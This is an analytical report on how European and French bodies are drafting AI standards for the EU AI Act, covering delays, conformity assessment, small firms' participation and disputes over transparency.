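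JTC 21 is still considering ISO/IEC 42001. From November 2025 to February 2026, it held an enquiry on adopting the text directly as a European standard, while acknowledging that it does not cover all the Act's requirements for quality management. If the text is adopted, a company could be certified to a European standard on AI management and still have no presumption of conformity with the Act. This may confuse small firms in particular.

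JTC 21 took up the subjects AFNOR had asked for under axis 2, but did not adopt the SC 42 texts AFNOR had counted on. This was not clearly a loss for France, because American and Chinese delegations help write SC 42's standards but have no vote in JTC 21.

### Standards for assessors

Axis 4, on the competence of certification bodies, has produced the least at European level of the axes that match a subject of the request. In 2024, JTC 21 published a technical report on AI conformity assessment, CEN/CLC/TR 17894, which analyses gaps but does not fill them. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the report defines what there is to assess in an AI system and reviews how far AI makes it harder to assess software engineering, data quality and engineering processes.

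The draft standard prEN 18285 covers the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43 of the AI Act. In December 2025 the committee had only just relaunched the drafting team, and it hoped to open a public enquiry by February 2026. ILNAS still listed the text as under development in July 2026.

International committees have done more, at least for auditors who examine a company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment are also preparing ISO/IEC 42007, and a consultation on an early draft ran until January 2026. The standard will offer a framework and guidance to people who design certification schemes in general, but a laboratory that wants to prove it can judge a robustness test will probably need something more specific.

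JTC 21 has completed a standard on competence, EN 18274, but it is for professional AI ethicists. Certification bodies would presumably have preferred one for assessors.

### A timetable that kept slipping

In 2022, AFNOR expected the harmonised standards by 31 October 2024. The Commission's 2023 request moved the deadline to April 2025. It later moved to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC then postponed adoption to 2026, as Smith reports. The first citation came almost two years after AFNOR's original date and covered one of ten subjects.

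Commission officials told the plenary in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The risk management team also had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the text. The Commission reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and identified changes the draft would need to qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission now checks every requested standard before the public enquiry. This adds work early on but should prevent a text from failing after years of negotiation.

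CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up standardisation. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, standards due in the last quarter of 2026 may skip the separate formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. This saves months but removes the last vote in which AFNOR or any other national body could reject the finished text, so delegations have to secure any changes by the end of the enquiry.

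The legislators eventually moved the law's deadlines as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the duties for high-risk systems only once standards and other support tools were in place. On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted an amendment that instead postponed them to fixed dates. A recital in the text lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among the problems (Council of the European Union, 2026). For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) points out that the content of these duties is unchanged. For AI in products under EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

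Whether this is enough time depends on how fast the remaining drafts move. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, dates from May 2026, so at the same pace the standard would be cited in spring 2027, about half a year before the first duties apply. At that pace, any draft that enters its enquiry after 18 December 2026 would be cited too late for the start of those duties. Standards on robustness and cybersecurity may take longer than EN 18286. They must specify how to test a system, and experts agree much less about that than about how a company should organise its work, which is what EN 18286 covers.

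## How French companies were drawn in, and who is still left out

For axis 6, on access to standards, Fauroux's slides list only the consultation platform. The problem behind the axis, ActuIA reported in 2022, was that many French companies did not see why standards mattered. Start-ups and small and mid-sized firms in particular had little contact with the people who write them. Bezombes, the chair of AFNOR's AI committee, replied that contributing was not only for large companies and that "the directions chosen will have a direct impact" on small firms.

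An open committee is of little use to a firm that cannot spare anyone to attend. France had 502 AI start-ups in 2021, employing 13,459 people, according to figures from the start-up association France Digitale that ActuIA reported. That is an average of about 27 employees each. Few firms of that size can lend an engineer to a committee for the years a harmonised standard can take to finish.

### Representation through associations

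At the end of 2021, AFNOR and the General Secretariat for Investment announced a partnership with France Digitale, an association of more than 1,800 start-ups and investors. The association would join AFNOR's AI committee and then the European and international ones, which had included very few start-ups, according to ActuIA. It would also publish work on what small technology firms needed from standards and regulation, and help them prepare. Its managing director, Maya Noël, expected the new rules to make some AI projects more expensive and warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies.

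Small firms have a similar arrangement at European level. Small Business Standards, an association that represents them, convenes the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This probably gives small firms more influence than any single start-up could have. The European Commission says the EU gives the association an average of 1.65 million euros a year for its standards work in all fields, but concedes that such organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills.

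An association can follow many drafts on behalf of hundreds of members. It is less able to judge whether a proposed test would work on a particular member's data, so it still needs some members to contribute technical knowledge.

### The platform and its workshops

AFNOR and Hub France IA launched the platform in October 2022, with France Digitale's support, for 16 months. They wanted to teach companies about AI regulation and standards, find out what companies needed, and build a lasting community whose members they could recruit to draft standards. The platform consisted of a private LinkedIn group, a website and online workshops, where participants could post anonymous comments on a shared board.

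Two introductory sessions in summer 2022, before the launch, drew 73 and 39 people. Nine further meetings, from October 2022 to April 2023, drew between 10 and 46 people each, for a total of 251 attendances. That total counts people again each time they came, so the nine meetings could have drawn anywhere from 46 to 251 different people. Hub France IA recruited participants through its own conferences and publicity, and they chose to come. It does not report how many worked for small firms.

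Hub France IA used these discussions to rate the "maturity" of AI users and AI providers as low, medium or high. It gives no criteria for the three levels, so the ratings are best read as the organisers' impressions.

| Topic | Users | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | No rating |
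| Environmental impact | No rating | Low |

The organisers judged that users knew too little about regulation and nothing about standards. They attributed this to many organisations having only recently begun to use AI, and to users, at the end of the supply chain, not needing training in standards for designing it. The second reason is only partly convincing, because an employer buying a recruitment tool would be in a stronger position if it knew which standards to ask for in the contract.

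The low ratings are more believable because the participants volunteered. If users who chose to attend workshops on AI standards knew nothing about them, other users are unlikely to have known more. For the same reason, the high rating for providers on bias is probably too high for the industry as a whole. Even the providers who attended said they sometimes cannot prevent bias because a client's dataset represents certain groups or situations too poorly. Most of the discussions also took place before the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act in June 2023, so the ratings are a poor guide to how well prepared companies are now.

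### What the companies asked for

Providers feared that the AI Act would have a colossal effect on their business. They expected to need standards to show compliance, which would mean paying both for the texts and for applying them. They thought small firms could hardly bear the cost. A small company must also work out which standards apply to it before buying any, and its engineers must then understand them. Both users and providers worried about how the Act would fit with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

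Hub France IA turned these complaints into recommendations. It asked for a full catalogue of legal, ethical and technical AI risks, with tools for ranking them by severity and likelihood. It also wanted a guide showing which standards are relevant to each characteristic of a system, and metrics that start-ups and small firms could apply.

The last request is hard to meet because a conclusive robustness test can require thousands of images, as in the factory example. A car maker can collect that many, but a start-up working on a rare disease may not be able to. A standard could allow firms to use shared test sets so that each would not have to collect its own, but it cannot make the results from a small sample more precise.

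Some of the requests have since been answered, though not always the most useful ones. Hub France IA wanted the skills and role of AI ethicists defined, and JTC 21 has completed a standard on this. But the committee set aside early work on the French-led risk catalogue, which a firm with 27 employees would surely have preferred to the standard on ethicists.

None of the recommendations deals with the price of standards, although providers had complained about it. AFNOR, which ran the workshops, sells standards, and the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* acknowledges that the French system depends partly on such sales. This may explain the omission, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

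Participants also wanted a way to assess AI's environmental impact, which is not among the six characteristics in axis 1 or the ten subjects of the Commission's request. A workshop on the subject in April 2023 drew 35 people, the third-highest attendance of the nine meetings. Hub France IA recommended a method for assessing an AI system over its whole life cycle, including its energy use and carbon footprint.

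AFNOR later produced Spec 2314, a general framework for "frugal" AI, meaning AI designed to use fewer resources. Fauroux's slides list it as 2310 and do not name the body that commissioned it. The ecology ministry was probably behind the project, because the slide about it carries the name of Juliette Fropier, head of AI at Ecolab, a unit of the ministry. If so, the demand came from the state as well as from companies. An AFNOR Spec is quicker to produce than a full standard, but following one brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

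### Private committees and public rules

The absence of small firms is part of a wider objection to the AI Act's reliance on standards. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the draft Act would take place in standardisation. If they are right, private committees make choices that would normally belong to legislators. People assessed by AI systems, such as job applicants, are even less likely than start-ups to have a say in them.

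Marion Ho-Dac, also a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that AI standards must take fundamental rights into account, because violations of those rights are among the risks that the Act is meant to reduce. Engineers can settle only part of how standards should do this. For example, a standard for recruitment software can specify how to measure the difference between the shares of men and women whom the software shortlists, but it is a political and legal matter how large a difference the law should tolerate.

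This is a reason to limit what standards decide rather than to do without them. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, think standards have an important role in encouraging good practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the Commission write common specifications to cover safety and fundamental rights concerns that harmonised standards miss. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for more independent and participatory oversight.

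The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It defended the present system by arguing that standards need industrial expertise and that companies are their main users. It also pointed to its own checks, saying that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and that it assesses each finished text before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object.

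These checks do less to protect small firms than to uphold the law. If a standard meets the legal requirements and its drafters have followed the proper procedure, the Commission has no power over its technical content. A test that satisfies the AI Act might therefore pass the review even if only large companies could afford it.

### Access to the texts and to the drafting

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU develops AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, along with the minutes and working documents of their meetings. It also called for consultants to name the clients they represented and for a better balance between industry and other interests.

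The European Commission answered that it did not have the experts' affiliations. JTC 21's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Outsiders therefore cannot easily find out how many AFNOR-appointed experts work for large companies.

According to the Commission, a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But an "independent" may be a consultant with industrial clients, so the figure may understate industry's share. The detailed results are on a platform that requires a login.

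The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, since they would exclude engineers from companies that provide AI. This is a good argument against excluding those engineers, but not against disclosure, because they could name their employers and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would first have to assess how it would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

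The law is clearer about finished standards. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards at issue, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the judgment as covering only standards cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, a start-up can now ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286 but not for the draft on risk management, which it could still influence. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but by then the drafters have made most of their choices.

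In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She decided the case on 25 November, and her office announced the outcome two days later. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards properly. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made further, non-binding suggestions. The outcome is milder than the announcement's headline, "Commission asked to enhance transparency", suggests.

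A regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 may do more. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the regulation would create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law. It would also strengthen the duty of national standards bodies, including AFNOR, to ensure that small firms, academics and civil society can take part effectively. The Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Free access would address one of the providers' complaints from the workshops, but companies would still have to pay to apply the standards, and AFNOR could lose some income.

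### The French strategy for 2025-2030

French policy already anticipates such a loss. The *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* calls a change in the business model of standardisation inevitable. AFNOR's coordination and steering committee drew up the strategy, according to EUROGIP's *The French standardization strategy for 2025-2030 is now available!* (2026). It covers the whole economy and lists AI among the fields where France wants to consolidate its international influence through European partnerships. It also aims for standards that prevent the use of AI from causing social or ethical harm. EUROGIP highlights planned standards work for machinery on AI safety systems, which will need certification by an outside body from 2027.

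To widen participation, the strategy promises small firms simpler and fairer access to standards. It also points to the research tax credit, which supports companies' spending on standards work. Because many current experts are close to retirement, it calls on companies to give standards work more weight in careers and suggests that they appoint chief standardisation officers. Such a post may suit an aircraft manufacturer, but a start-up with 27 employees will not create one. The tax credit is more useful to a firm of that size, though the firm still loses an engineer's working time to meetings.

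The strategy also aims to produce a strategic standard in less than twelve months, and CEN and CENELEC have allowed France to test a fast procedure, the "normes éclair" (lightning standards). Faster drafting would make it cheaper for a small firm to follow the drafting of a standard from start to finish. But firms outside the committees would have less time to find out about a draft, so AFNOR would have to alert them much earlier. The strategy's seven objectives include the twelve-month limit but no target for how many small firms should take part.
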